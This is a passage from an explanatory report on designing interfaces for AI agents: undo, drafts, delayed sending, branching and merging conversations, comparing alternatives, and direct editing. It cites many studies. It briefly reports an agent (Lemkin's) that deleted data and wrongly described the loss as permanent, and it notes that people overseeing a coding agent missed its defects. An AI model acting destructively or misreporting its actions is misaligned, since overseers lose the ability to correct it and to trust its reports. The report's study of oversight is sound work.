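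Designers probably shouldn't assume that people notice 99 percent of mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident in their oversight but missed defects with no visible sign, because they ran generic checks. Noticing a mistake also doesn't help if the user doesn't know she can undo it. Lemkin saw the deletion but at first had reason to think it was permanent.

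The calculation also overstates the benefit of asking because people sometimes approve actions without reading them. If they stop only half of the unwanted actions, the expected time saved in the table's first row falls from 19.4 to 9.7 seconds. That is slightly less than the 10 seconds the question takes, so acting first becomes faster on average. Checks can also block actions that the user wants. When Zhuang and colleagues had a small model review every action and block those it judged unsafe, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 62.2 to 34.1 percent. A person would probably make different mistakes from a small model, but the formula doesn't account for the loss when someone wrongly refuses a useful action. However, asking could take less time if one approval of a whole plan covered many steps.

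If the agent asks the organiser for approval before booking a venue, she can catch a misunderstanding of her current goal. But she would probably have approved a venue for 200 people while she still wanted a conference. To protect her if her goal changes, the agent has to keep the booking reversible until she has seen enough of the plan to judge it.

### Drafts, delayed sending and labels

The simplest approach is to leave the irreversible step until last. The agent can save all eight emails as drafts while it prepares the budget and programme. The organiser can then read everything together, and if she decides on a workshop instead, nobody outside has heard about the conference. She loses little by waiting, provided she reads the drafts soon.

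Patil and colleagues suggest that outside services could support this with a dry run, which shows what a request would do without carrying it out. Some cloud computing services already offer one. A dry run of the booking could show the date, the deposit and the cancellation terms before the agent pays. A dry run of an email can show its recipients and text, but not how people will act after reading it, such as a speaker turning down another invitation.

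If the organiser doesn't want to approve every message, the agent can queue emails and send them after a delay unless she cancels. The delay raises the chance that she notices a mistake in time, and she can undo it by pressing a button. Its length should depend on the mistake it is meant to catch. Thirty seconds may be enough to spot a wrong address, but the organiser changed her mind after reading the whole programme, so she might need until the next morning. During a long delay, another group may take the venue or a speaker may accept another invitation. If the venue offers a provisional hold, that would be better than either paying or waiting.

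Businesses can use a buffer to protect records from an agent's mistakes. CJ Combs, a consultant, told IT Brew about an agent that updates job records for a cleaning company and might overwrite a good record with a bad one. He added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary space and notifies an employee, who can undo a mistake. For another client, whose agent schedules sales meetings, he added a confirmation step that shows the proposed schedule first. Each design suits its task, because a company can quietly correct its own records but can't withdraw a meeting that a customer has already seen in their calendar.

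Labels can show the user which steps need her attention. A useful label would state the consequence and any deadline, such as "cancel by Friday or lose the deposit" or "cannot be recalled once sent". The agent should use them sparingly, because if all forty budget lines carried warnings, she would learn to ignore the one on the booking.

The information in a label should come from the service or from a developer who has tested the undo, not from the model's guess, because a model can be wrong in either direction. Lemkin's agent described a recoverable loss as permanent, which only delayed his attempt at the rollback. If an agent labelled a non-refundable deposit as refundable, the organiser might approve the payment because of the label.

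## Branching a conversation or an agent's run

With undo, the organiser has to choose between her plans. If she rolls her project back to the point before the budget, she gets a clean start on the workshop but loses the conference plan, and she doesn't yet know whether twenty people would come to a workshop. Branching would let her keep both plans.

### What a branch copies and what it isolates

An ordinary chat with a language model is a single line of messages. Each time the user writes, the software sends the model the conversation so far, or as much of it as fits, and the model uses that text to write the next message. In a branching interface, the messages form a tree, in which one message can have several continuations. The model's context is the path from the first message to the user's current position, and it excludes messages on other branches.

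Suppose the organiser and her agent exchanged eight messages about her field, her spending limit and possible dates, then twelve more that produced the conference plan. She returns to the eighth message, starts a branch and spends six messages on a workshop. The context on that branch grows to 8 + 6 = 14 messages and excludes the twelve that produced the conference plan. If she had asked for the workshop at the end of the original chat, the context would have grown to 8 + 12 + 6 = 26 messages, with those twelve in the middle.

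Telling the model to forget the conference would only add another message. The model may drop the lecture theatre but keep something she never thought to reject, such as an hour-long slot for each speaker.

In *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025) argue for branching partly on the basis of an experiment by Laban and colleagues, who simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. The models scored 39 percent lower on average when instructions arrived over several turns than when they arrived all at once. They made assumptions too early, relied too much on their own previous answers and often failed to recover from a wrong turn. The organiser's situation is a little different, because she replaced her goal, while the simulated users revealed a fixed goal piece by piece. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before, and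 newer ones may cope better.

She has to choose carefully where to start the branch. If she branches after the agent first wrote "200 attendees", the workshop branch inherits that figure. If she branches before that, she has to explain again why she wants a workshop, as she would after rewinding the conversation.

### ContextBranch's four operations

Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari built ContextBranch, a small software library for chat applications, around four operations modelled on version control.

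- **Checkpoint** saves the exact list of messages at a chosen moment. The software computes the checkpoint's identifier from the messages themselves, so identical histories always get the same identifier, and a saved checkpoint never changes.
- **Branch** copies a checkpoint's messages into a new line that grows separately. If the checkpoint contains the messages S_C and the user then adds the messages Δ_B, the context of the branch is S_B = S_C ⊕ Δ_B, where ⊕ means placing one list after the other.
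- **Switch** replaces the model's whole context with that of another branch.
- **Inject** copies selected messages from one branch into another.

In their worked example, a programmer has a data-processing job that takes 45 minutes and must finish within an hour. After twelve exchanges about speeding up the Python code, the programmer saves a checkpoint and asks on a new branch about rewriting the slow parts in Rust, another programming language. A second branch from the same checkpoint continues with Python. The programmer decides against Rust, but one answer on the Rust branch suggested a better way of reading large files that would also help in Python. The programmer injects that message into the Python branch without bringing over the rest of the Rust discussion.

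ContextBranch places an injected message right after the shared history, before anything the receiving branch has added. This keeps the tree tidy, but the model then reads a transcript in which it seems to have had the advice about files from the start and ignored it in every later answer.

Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari wrote 30 artificial programming conversations to test the effect of isolating tangents. Each opened with five or six exchanges about a problem, such as a dashboard that loaded slowly because of inefficient database queries. Three tangents followed, such as whether to rewrite the interface with different tools, and then a final question returned to the original problem. GPT-4 received an average of 31 messages in the linear version and 13 in the branched version, where the tangents stayed on their own branches. It answered the final question in both versions, and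 a separate GPT-4 session scored the answers from 1 to 10 without being told which version each came from.

| Criterion | Linear | Branched |
|---|---|---|
| Use of relevant earlier discussion | 7.37 | 7.87 |
| Focus | 8.70 | 9.10 |
| Accuracy | 9.03 | 9.07 |
| Overall | 8.46 | 8.67 |

The overall gain was 2.5 percent (p = .010). Branching improved 20 of the 30 answers, made no difference to nine and slightly worsened one. The change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. One of the two largest gains came in a conversation about tidying up 600 lines of code for a small team. The linear answer digressed into database migration and live notifications, both topics from the tangents, while the branched answer kept to the code.

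So old tangents can leak into later answers, though in this test they did little harm on average. The experiment is weaker evidence about rejected ideas. The organiser's conference is an alternative answer to the same request, with dates and prices that could be mistaken for workshop details, so it may affect a model's later answers more than a digression about notifications would. Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari report that the biggest gains involved conflicting options, but the tangents in the case they describe at length are only off-topic. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and using it to grade its own answers may have introduced a bias. A more useful test would give current models a rejected plan and count how many of its assumptions appear in the next plan.

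### Branching in ChatGPT

OpenAI added branching to the ChatGPT website on September 4, 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), any logged-in user could hover over a message, open a menu and select "Branch in new chat". Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature* (2025) explained that the new chat includes everything up to that message and leaves the original intact. It gave the example of a marketing team trying a formal tone on one branch and a humorous one on another.

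However, ChatGPT did not display branches as a tree. BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got A Useful New Feature No Other Chatbot Can Match* noted that they appeared as separate chats, not nested under the original. The user therefore has to remember which chat came from which, and the organiser would soon have several chats about an event. In *Branching conversations for long-term learning and projects*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Mohitupa asked for something closer to an outline, with side questions grouped under each lesson. A reply recommended the existing branch command, which copies the chat but does not create an outline.

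ChatGPT's memory feature may also make its branches less separate than they look. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains that memories are not linked to specific conversations and remain after the user deletes a chat. In January 2026, OpenAI improved ChatGPT's ability to find details in past chats for paying users who allow it. If the organiser asks on the workshop branch what she decided about catering, ChatGPT could plausibly retrieve the decision about lunch for 200 from the conference branch.

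She can turn memory off, or create a project with project-only memory, where chats can draw on other chats in the same project but on nothing outside it. That setting would separate her two plans only if she kept them in different projects. Most people would probably put both in one project called "Event", where chats about one plan could still draw on chats about the other.

### How people used branches in CanvasConvo

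Amin and colleagues questioned eight heavy users, and seven had trouble trying alternatives without losing context. One kept 15 to 20 ChatGPT tabs open, each for a different line of thought. Another typed "BRANCH:" into the chat to mark where a new idea began. In response, Amin and colleagues built CanvasConvo. Their paper on it has appeared under more than one title.

CanvasConvo shows a conversation in two linked views, an ordinary chat and a zoomable canvas. On the canvas, every message is a box, and every branch has its own area with a label and an automatic summary. Users can start a branch from any message, and the branch copies the history up to that point.

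Twenty-four other people, most of them experienced users of language models, tried CanvasConvo for five days. They began with a required exercise, such as drawing up a learning plan or a weekly routine, in which the researchers encouraged them to create several branches. They then used it for their own work. According to the logs, they held 165 conversations, created 79 branches and opened branches 93 times. They created about three branches each, including some during the exercise.

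Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the counts don't show that people often returned to old branches. Participants opened branches only slightly more often than they created them, and the logs don't distinguish a first look at a new branch from a later return. The interviews are better evidence that some people went back. One participant found an idea she had abandoned and continued from there. Another reused the same prompt on several branches to compare a plan for an hour a day with one for twenty minutes.

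Some participants used branches to divide up a task. The woman who went back to her abandoned idea also made one branch for materials and another for logistics, the guest list and a to-do list. Isolating branches can cause problems when they hold parts of the same plan. If she shortens the guest list on the second branch, the model on the first doesn't receive that change and may list more materials than she needs.

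After five days, 91 percent of participants agreed that they could easily guide the system, 83 percent felt in control of the conversation and its outcomes, and 65 percent felt that the ideas they developed belonged to them. Amin and colleagues had no comparison system, so the high ratings for guidance and control might be due as much to the underlying model as to branching.

Chat made up 47 percent of logged interactions and the canvas 28 percent. One participant scrolled through the chat out of habit and never used the canvas, and another found switching between the two confusing. A third said, "I didn't know what the branch knows and what it doesn't know." The branches were working correctly, but he couldn't see what they had inherited. Amin and colleagues suggest marking the shared history and giving each branch a summary. For the organiser, a line at the top of the new chat would be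 enough: "Includes your dates and spending limit. Leaves out the conference plan."

Li, Qin and Lee (2026) also arranged conversations with AI as trees in *Branchat*, an interface for finding earlier parts of long conversations. They presented it in the extended abstracts of CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. In *Evaluating Node-tree Interfaces for AI Explainability*, Wang, Friedman and colleagues (2025) tested a tree that instead splits each answer into connected boxes. Users can ask about a box, delete it or generate it again, but the tree does not hold alternative conversations.

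Ten business users tried that tree and ten others used an ordinary chatbot. For a problem-solving task, 80 percent of the tree group were positive about using the AI's suggestions in real life, compared with 70 percent of the chatbot group, a difference of one person. The tree group did better on exploring and deciding but worse on problem-solving, although the paper's conclusion credits the tree with improving problem-solving. The study gives some reason to think people like seeing a complicated answer laid out, but it is not evidence that branching helps them change direction.

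### Rewinding a team of agents to test a change

Branching an agent's run requires copies of its files as well as its messages. If the conference and workshop branches both save a budget to the same folder, the second budget will overwrite the first. OpenAI's Codex app, released in February 2026 for managing several coding agents at once, avoids this by keeping their changes in separate working copies of a project. Speakers' inboxes can't be copied this way, so both branches would email the same eight people.

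Developers also use branching to find out why an agent went wrong. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool for teams of agents that work by sending each other messages. It saves the agents' state before every message, including state that their tools may have changed. A developer can reset the team to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. An overview of the messages and edits helps the developer keep track of the attempts.

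Epperson and colleagues tested it with a team of five agents. One planned the work, and the others wrote code, ran code, read files and browsed the web. One task was to find how many at-bats a particular baseball player had in 1977. The team exchanged 71 messages, more than 6,000 words, and gave the wrong answer. Fourteen participants looked for the mistakes in runs like this, then tried to correct them by editing messages. They mostly made three kinds of edit: adding more detailed instructions, simplifying what an agent had to do, and changing the plan.

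Each edit lets a person test a "what if" question. The organiser could go back to the message in which a planning agent told the others to expect 200 people, change the number to 20 and see which later choices changed. If the venue changed but the event still lasted two days, she would learn that the agent's choice of length probably did not depend on the headcount, which she might never have learned from reading the original run.

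A developer should be careful about drawing conclusions from a single rerun, because agents can behave differently even when nobody changes anything. Suppose a team of agents succeeds at a task 30 percent of the time. If the developer makes a useless edit after a failed run and tries again, the edit has a 30 percent chance of seeming to work. If she reruns the edited version three times, the chance that all three runs succeed is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. Epperson and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing tasks on which their team of agents consistently failed, but they still list determining whether an edit had an effect as an open challenge. Repeated reruns help, but they take more time and computation.

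### Why merging is harder than branching

The organiser may eventually want something from both plans. Version control software can merge two versions of a file by comparing each with the version they started from. It keeps any change made in only one version. Where both versions changed the same passage, it reports a conflict for a person to resolve. Because it compares only text, it can miss a conflict between the goals behind the two plans.

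Imagine that her plan had three sections, all undecided when she created the branches.

| Section | Conference branch | Workshop branch | Result of the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | 200 people | 20 people | Conflict: the organiser must choose |
| Recording | Film every session for the sponsors | Still undecided | Film every session for the sponsors |
| Ground rules | Still undecided | Share unpublished results in confidence | Share unpublished results in confidence |

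The software reports one conflict, over attendance, and she resolves it by choosing 20. Under the merged plan, 20 people would share unpublished results in confidence while a crew films them for the sponsors. Each section made sense on its own branch. The software merged the recording and ground-rules sections without reporting a conflict because each had changed on only one branch.

Merging conversations is harder still, because they have no neat sections to compare. ContextBranch's inject operation merges selected messages into another branch. It is meant to reject a message from the model that contradicts the receiving branch, such as "Let's use Rust" on a branch committed to Python, but the published algorithm does not specify how to recognise a contradiction. It also skips the check for the user's own messages, which Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari consider always safe because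 they add new information. But people state their goals in their own messages, and those goals can conflict with the receiving branch. If the organiser injected her request for a 200-seat venue into the workshop branch, ContextBranch would accept it without checking.

CanvasConvo can't merge branches. One participant wanted to combine two ideas to see how they would look, and some people used saved prompts to summarise results and carry them across branches. Other tools offer merging. *ChatGraPhT* (Kimm and Tan, 2025) describes a visual map of a conversation on which users can branch and merge ideas. *Canvas Chat*, an open-source chat program, lets users select several messages and combine them into a summary. Because that summary has more than one parent, the conversation is no longer a tree but a directed acyclic graph, a network whose links never loop back.

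A convenient summary may hide a conflict that a person should settle. If the organiser asks a model to combine her two plans, it could produce a well-written proposal for a one-day event with 80 guests, which is too many for twenty people to work on one problem and too few to satisfy the sponsors. If both branches already have venues booked, she will still have to cancel one after merging the plans.

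It would be safer for her to choose the goal first and then look in the other branch for anything that serves it. If she settles on the workshop, she can copy the dates when speakers are free, since these don't depend on the format. She can use the caterer's prices but has to recalculate the total, and should check whether the caterer accepts orders for twenty. She should leave out the filming. The interface could make this easier by showing why each item was in the plan, if the agent recorded the reason when it added the item.

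## Comparing alternatives side by side

Once the organiser has a conference plan and a workshop plan on separate branches, she has to choose between them. If she reads one plan, closes it and opens the other, she has to compare the second with her memory of the first. She may remember that the conference was expensive but forget that half the cost was the venue. With both plans on one screen, she can look back and forth. Experiments also suggest that people judge an option differently when they have another to compare it with.

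### Judging one design or several

In *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right*, Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues tested whether people criticise a design more freely when they have seen others. They drew three paper versions of a touch screen for controlling a house's temperature. All three did the same things, but one had round dials, one had drop-down lists and one had sliders on a timeline. Of 48 students and recent graduates, 36 tried only one version (12 for each) and the other 12 tried all three. Those 12 used the versions one at a time, then had all of them at hand while they gave ratings and answered questions.

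| Version | Rating out of 10, seen alone | Rating, seen with the others | Positive comments per person, seen alone | Positive comments, seen with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dials | 9.08 | 8.13 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Lists | 8.83 | 8.39 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Sliders | 7.92 | 6.89 | 5.8 | 2.3 |

People rated every version lower when they had seen all three, although the drop for the lists fell just short of statistical significance (p = .064). Praise fell for all three versions. Criticism rose clearly only for the sliders, the weakest version, from about two negative comments per person to five. None of the 36 people who saw a single version rejected it, while three of the 12 who saw all of them rejected one outright. The dials scored slightly above the lists when people saw only one version and slightly below when they saw all three. That difference is too small to rely on, but it shows how rating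 designs separately could lead to a different choice than comparing them directly.

Tohidi and colleagues suggest that people hold back criticism of a single design because they don't want to disappoint whoever is running the test, and that people shown three designs can see that nobody has settled on one yet. Fear of disappointing someone probably matters less with an AI system, since the organiser is unlikely to worry about hurting an agent's feelings. But they also suggest that people who have tried several designs have more experience to judge from, which applies to the organiser too. If she has seen only one conference plan, she can't easily tell whether £90 a head is a lot for catering or whether two days is too long.

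Tohidi and colleagues expected the group that saw three versions of a design to suggest more improvements, but found no significant difference in the number of substantial suggestions. If the agent shows the organiser three conferences at different venues, the comparison may help her reject two of them, but it may not lead her to think of holding a workshop instead.

### Making several designs before getting feedback

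A person can also work on several designs in parallel before getting feedback on any of them. Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010), in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, compared this with improving one design after another. They asked 33 people, mostly students and none professional designers, to make web advertisements for a design magazine. Everyone made five prototypes and then a final ad. The 17 people in the serial group received a critique after each prototype. The 16 in the parallel group made three prototypes, received critiques of all three, then made two more and received critiques of those. Both groups had ten minutes for each prototype and received the same amount of feedback. For each critique, an experimenter picked three statements about graphic design from a prepared list.

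The researchers then ran all 33 final ads on the social network MySpace for 15 days. They also asked four of the magazine's editors and three advertising professionals to rate the ads without knowing which group had made them.

| Measure | Parallel | Serial |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per million showings | 445.0 | 397.9 |
| Average time visitors spent on the magazine's site | 31.3 s | 12.9 s |
| Expert rating out of 50 | 24.4 | 21.7 |
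| Similarity of each person's ads (higher means more alike) | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| Gain in confidence, on a 20-point scale | 2.5 | 0.4 |

All of these differences favour the parallel group, but some rest on little data. MySpace shows successful ads more often, so the fairest comparison of clicks comes from the first five days, when each group's ads were shown about 80,000 times. In that time, the parallel ads got 44 clicks and the serial ads got 26. The experts rated the parallel ads less than three points higher out of 50, and their ratings did not predict which ads people clicked on.

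The greater variety of the parallel group's ads does not seem to explain why they did better, because people whose ads varied more did not get more clicks or better ratings. The 14 participants with some design experience made less varied ads than the novices did, and their ads performed better. Dow and colleagues think experienced designers may already know which directions are worth trying.

The paper offers two other explanations for the result. People who read several critiques together may have learned more about what makes an ad work. They may also have been less attached to any single ad. Eight of the 17 people in the serial group took the feedback as negative, compared with none of the 16 in the parallel group. One serial participant described finding a good idea and improving it, and said, "So I pretty much stuck with the same idea."

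A later study, *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design*, also found that parallel prototyping led to more successful designs, more confidence and wider exploration. Its participants seemed largely unaware of these benefits. If that is typical, people won't often ask an AI system for several options unless the interface suggests it.

The experiment with ads gives the organiser a reason to ask for three plans before commenting on any of them. If she asked for cheaper catering as soon as she saw the first budget, she would be starting the serial approach. But both groups in the experiment made the same number of ads, so the result shows the benefit of delaying feedback until there are several designs. It is only indirect evidence that a person gains from receiving several finished plans, because the organiser would miss whatever the participants learned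 by making the ads themselves.

### Interfaces for running alternatives in parallel

Most software makes it awkward to keep alternatives together. In *Variation in Element and Action*, Terry, Mynatt and colleagues distinguish iterations, which are versions of one solution at different stages of revision, from variations, which are different solutions a person is considering at the same time. Undo histories and saved versions handle iterations well, but a person who finds two promising settings for an image filter has to stop, copy the file, and set everything up again to try the other one.

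In the image editor Parallel Pies, each command's dialog box has a button that saves the current preview as a new variation. The variations share one workspace, which the program divides like a pie, so a picture of a star might show one slice from each variation. The user can rotate the slices to see a different part of each. A command can change one variation or all of them, and each variation has its own history.

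Changing all the variations together saves the user from repeating a correction in each copy. If the conference and workshop plans are in different chats and the dates move by a week, the organiser has to correct both and may forget one. An image editor can run exactly the same command on every version, but a language model that rewrites two plans to fit a new date may also make other changes, and different ones in each. It would be safer to keep shared facts such as the date in one place and have both plans draw on them.

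In *Subjunctive Interfaces*, Lunzer and Hornbæk apply the same idea to other kinds of software. Their interfaces let people set up several independent scenarios, view them side by side, and change many of them at once. One example is a browser for 828 records about business activity in Maryland. In the ordinary version, the user picks a county, an industry and a year, and sees one record. To rank a county's industries by payroll, she has to select each industry in turn and remember or write down the figure. In the parallel version, she can display all the industries together, then move the whole set to the next year with one click.

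Their studies found that people needed time to benefit. In the first, participants were more satisfied with the parallel version and made fewer notes on paper, but they finished no faster, mainly because some had trouble setting up and controlling the scenarios. The researchers redesigned the interface and tested it over five sessions. By the end, people completed tasks 27 percent faster than with the ordinary browser. The tasks involved looking up numbers and had right answers, so the studies didn't test whether people would choose a better event. They do show how much an interface can reduce what people have to remember, and that its controls can at first take as much time as they save.

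Lunzer and Hornbæk also describe cases where full parallel copies aren't worth having. If a change has an obvious and isolated effect, such as a new font on a label, a small preview of the label is enough. And if two choices don't affect each other, the user can settle them separately without seeing every combination. The organiser doesn't need nine complete plans to choose between three invitation designs and three caterers. But the size of the event affects the venue, the budget and the programme, so she needs to see whole plans to compare 20 people with 200.

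### How generative AI can narrow the search

Several experiments have found that people using generative AI explored less than expected, even though an AI system can produce ten plans almost as easily as one. *Inkspire* (Lin, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) cites two of them. In the first, by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024), people designed an avatar for a chatbot. Those who used an image generator had fewer ideas, with less variety and originality, than those who used an image search engine or worked unaided. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suggest that participants copied keywords from the brief into their prompts, which limited the images they got back. In the second, people who used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 to think of ways to protect an egg dropped from ten metres came up with more ideas but stayed fixated on particular solutions.

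AI can also make different people's work more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) studied short stories and found, as reported in *FocusGen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026), that access to a language model improved individual work but reduced the diversity of ideas across writers. This problem differs from fixation because a writer might consider plenty of ideas and choose one that is new to her, without knowing that the model has offered much the same idea to many other people. Each writer benefits, so none has much reason to stop using the model. An organiser might likewise be happy with a programme that every other organiser in her field is also getting.

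Some early results were more positive. Lin and colleagues also describe DesignAID, which used language models and image generators to show people a wide range of ideas. People found it more inspiring than search-based tools, although they rated its ideas as less valuable.

These studies tested models that are now well out of date, and newer ones might give more varied answers or respond better when asked for variety. The more recent evidence is mixed. Bhat, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, asked 14 people to redesign the Google or Apple health app with Figma Make, an AI tool that turns descriptions into working interfaces. Participants' charts and other visualisations varied a lot, but when they added a conversational assistant, the designs converged on a familiar chat window. Participants often kept or adapted features that the model had added without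 being asked, and slow generation affected how freely they tried new versions. All 14 used the AI tool, so we can't tell how much of the convergence came from the model, and people who use chatbots every day might also draw a chat window if they were designing on paper.

The model itself can also narrow the results. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* that generative models have their own kind of design fixation, because unbalanced training data and the way a model works can both push its outputs toward familiar solutions. The user's prompts may narrow them further. Asking for more options may then produce more copies of the same idea.

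For example, Choi and colleagues had an AI system generate sets of nine images for tasks such as designing a bedroom, while a general-purpose assistant, instructed to think outside the box, criticised and revised each image. They measured variety with CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers whose distance apart reflects how much the images differ in content and appearance. The average distance between bedrooms was only 0.05. When they used real people's stated preferences to guide the images, the distance was between 0.20 and 0.25, depending on how they asked the questions. The assistant's nine bedrooms therefore had much less variety than nine people would have supplied.

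### Tools that try to widen the range

Deciding how options should differ before generating them can make them more varied. Luminate, a writing tool, generates dimensions that the user can adjust, then produces options along them. For the organiser's event, the dimensions might be size, length, and how much time people spend listening. An agent could then propose an evening lecture for 200, a one-day meeting for 80 and a three-day workshop for 20, instead of three versions of the same conference. The organiser would also see from the dimensions that the number of guests is a choice.

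Choi and colleagues object that Luminate takes its dimensions from what the user has already written, so the options stay within the user's existing view of the problem. If the organiser asks for a conference, the dimensions may be ticket price, venue and number of speakers, and a workshop might never appear. She could add a dimension herself, but she would have to think of it first.

Inkspire, a tool by Lin and colleagues, uses analogies to move product designers away from their first prompt. A designer who wants a "protective" car can ask for things from nature, fashion or architecture that convey protection, and might get a tortoise, an armadillo or a bunker. She picks one and sketches, and the system generates a new image after every pen stroke. It turns each image into a faint line drawing under her canvas. Professional car designers had told the researchers that AI images looked "too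 complete" to build on, and the rough lines are meant to make the design feel unfinished again.

Six professional designers and six novices used both Inkspire and a more basic tool with a prompt box and a sketching canvas. On a seven-point scale, they rated Inkspire higher for exploration (5.83 against 3.83) and for inspiration (5.92 against 4.00). Their prompts also varied more with Inkspire. With the basic tool, one participant began with "serenity lamp" and kept adding details such as clear glass and a black base. With Inkspire, the same person tried silk, a river and a waterfall as starting points for a chair.

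The prompts differed partly because Inkspire supplies a menu of unrelated objects to use as prompts. Neither the prompts nor the ratings show whether the lamps and chairs were more varied or better. Inkspire also leads people through ideas one at a time. It keeps a visible history of the images, but users can't develop the tortoise and the bunker in parallel or go back to an earlier set of analogies.

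FocusGen, which Choi and colleagues presented in August 2026, uses simulated viewers to produce varied images. It has a bank of 1,000 personas, each with an age, job and other details drawn from US census data and a life story written by a language model. A designer chooses a group of personas, writes a brief and asks the group about their preferences. The model answers as each persona, generates an image to suit those answers, then criticises and revises it up to five times. The designer sees all the results in one gallery and can open any image to read the persona's reasons.

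Across five design tasks, sets of nine images made with personas had an average CLIP distance of 0.19, compared with 0.12 for sets made with the general-purpose assistant. Twenty people who compared the sets also tended to find the persona sets more varied. But the persona prompts were far longer and differed from one another, so the gain may have come from the extra text rather than the simulated people. Choi and colleagues point out that random images would also score well on CLIP distance, because it doesn't measure whether an image fits the brief.

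Real people's preferences still produced more variety than the personas did. With an open-ended question about preferences, the average distance was 0.26 for people and 0.19 for personas. It is also unclear whether a persona's taste matches any real person's. When the researchers built personas from 27 people and compared how each person and their persona ranked the same images, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (r = .26, p = .19).

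Sixteen creative professionals then tried FocusGen on tasks such as designing a poster for a coffee festival. One was impressed by a poster based on a caffeine molecule, an approach she had not considered. On average, participants gave a near-neutral 3.9 out of 7 to the statement that FocusGen was more effective than repeatedly changing a text prompt. Choi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from that score, because everyone used their usual tool first and the two tools ran on different models. In another task, two participants switched the personas from one gender to another, and robots appeared among the mascots for a beauty fair. They found this useful, but it may reflect a stereotype in the model. Such an image can give a designer a new idea, but it is not reliable evidence of what real visitors would like.

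The organiser could use the method by asking an agent how a doctoral student, a sponsor and a senior researcher would each design the event. The student might want time to work with other people, so something like a workshop would appear on the screen as an option. The organiser should still ask a few real students before booking anything.

### How many options to show

A gallery of 20 or 30 images can be pleasant to browse, but few people want to read 30 event plans. Choice overload is the idea that too many options make people choose badly, feel less satisfied or put off choosing. The evidence for a general effect is weak. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero. The results varied a great deal, with extra options hurting in some experiments and helping in others.

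*Choice overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) identifies four factors that affect whether a large set of options causes trouble: how complex the options are, how difficult the decision task is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and what they are trying to do, since browsing is easier than having to pick one. Most of this research concerns consumer products, so applying it to AI output takes some guesswork. But the organiser seems to be at risk on all four counts, because event plans are long and differ in many ways at once, she doesn't yet know what she wants, and she eventually has to commit to one.

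A simple model shows when a few options are better than many. Suppose that options vary in how good the organiser would find them, with the same average and a standard deviation of σ. Let ρ be the correlation between the quality of any two options in the set, so that a ρ near 1 means they tend to be good or bad together. If quality follows a normal distribution and she always recognises the best option, her expected gain over taking one at random is

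σ × m(n) × √(1 − ρ),

where m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.85 for three draws and 1.87 for twenty.

| Options | Correlation (ρ) | Expected gain | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 contrasting | 0.1 | 0.80σ | 3 |
| 20 contrasting | 0.1 | 1.77σ | 190 |
| 3 near-copies | 0.9 | 0.27σ | 3 |
| 20 near-copies | 0.9 | 0.59σ | 190 |

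Three contrasting options are more useful than twenty near-copies, even before counting reading time. Twenty contrasting options would be better still if reading took no time and the user never misjudged one. But at ten minutes per plan, reading twenty would take her more than three hours, compared with half an hour for three. She would also find it harder to recognise the best one, and if she gave up and picked at random, she would lose the benefit of having more options.

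The correlation in this model is between how good the options are, not how similar they look. Two invitations in different colours may look nothing alike but both name the wrong event. The model also assumes that making the options more different doesn't lower their average quality. But an agent could easily make three plans differ by including a bad one, such as a week-long retreat she can't afford, which would mostly make the other two look good.

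The right number of options therefore depends on how quickly she can judge each one. For whole plans, two or three that differ in format would probably suit her. Each should fit on a single page and use the same headings in the same order, so that she can easily compare details such as budgets. After she has settled on a workshop, she might ask for twenty titles, because she can read them in a minute and skip any poor ones.

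## Editing the AI's output directly

After the organiser settles on a workshop, many of the changes she wants are small. The agent's invitation is good apart from its second paragraph, which still sounds like an advertisement for a big conference. She can describe the problem in a prompt and let the agent rewrite the invitation, or click on the paragraph and change it herself. Interface designers were studying this second approach long before language models existed.

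### Direct manipulation

In 1983, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave the name direct manipulation to a style of interface that users were unusually enthusiastic about. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) explains three principles these interfaces shared. They kept the object the user cared about on the screen, ideally in its final form. Users acted on it by pointing, dragging or pressing labelled buttons instead of typing commands in a complex syntax. Each action was quick, small and reversible, and users could see its effect immediately. When the organiser drags a session from the morning to the afternoon in a calendar, she sees it move and can drag it back.

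Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, who described the gulfs of execution and evaluation, also tried to explain why some interfaces feel more direct than others. Semantic distance is the gap between what a person means and what the interface lets her express. Articulatory distance is the gap between the meaning of an action and its physical form. Dragging a session down the page has a shorter articulatory distance than typing "move the ten o'clock session to after lunch" because the gesture resembles the change. They also wrote about engagement, the feeling of acting directly on the objects rather than through an intermediary.

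Masson and colleagues argue that chat interfaces bring back the problems that direct manipulation solved. Users describe the text they want instead of editing it directly, and the results accumulate in a scrolling history.

### Why prompts are poor at local changes

To replace one word with a synonym by prompt, the organiser has to say which word she means, where it is, what to do with it, and that everything else should stay the same. If "session" appears eleven times and she wants to change only the fourth, she has to describe which one she means. The model may still change other text. Masson and colleagues cite earlier research in which models ignored "do not" instructions or even did what the instructions prohibited. Newer models probably follow such instructions better, but a failed request still stays in the conversation, where it can affect later answers.

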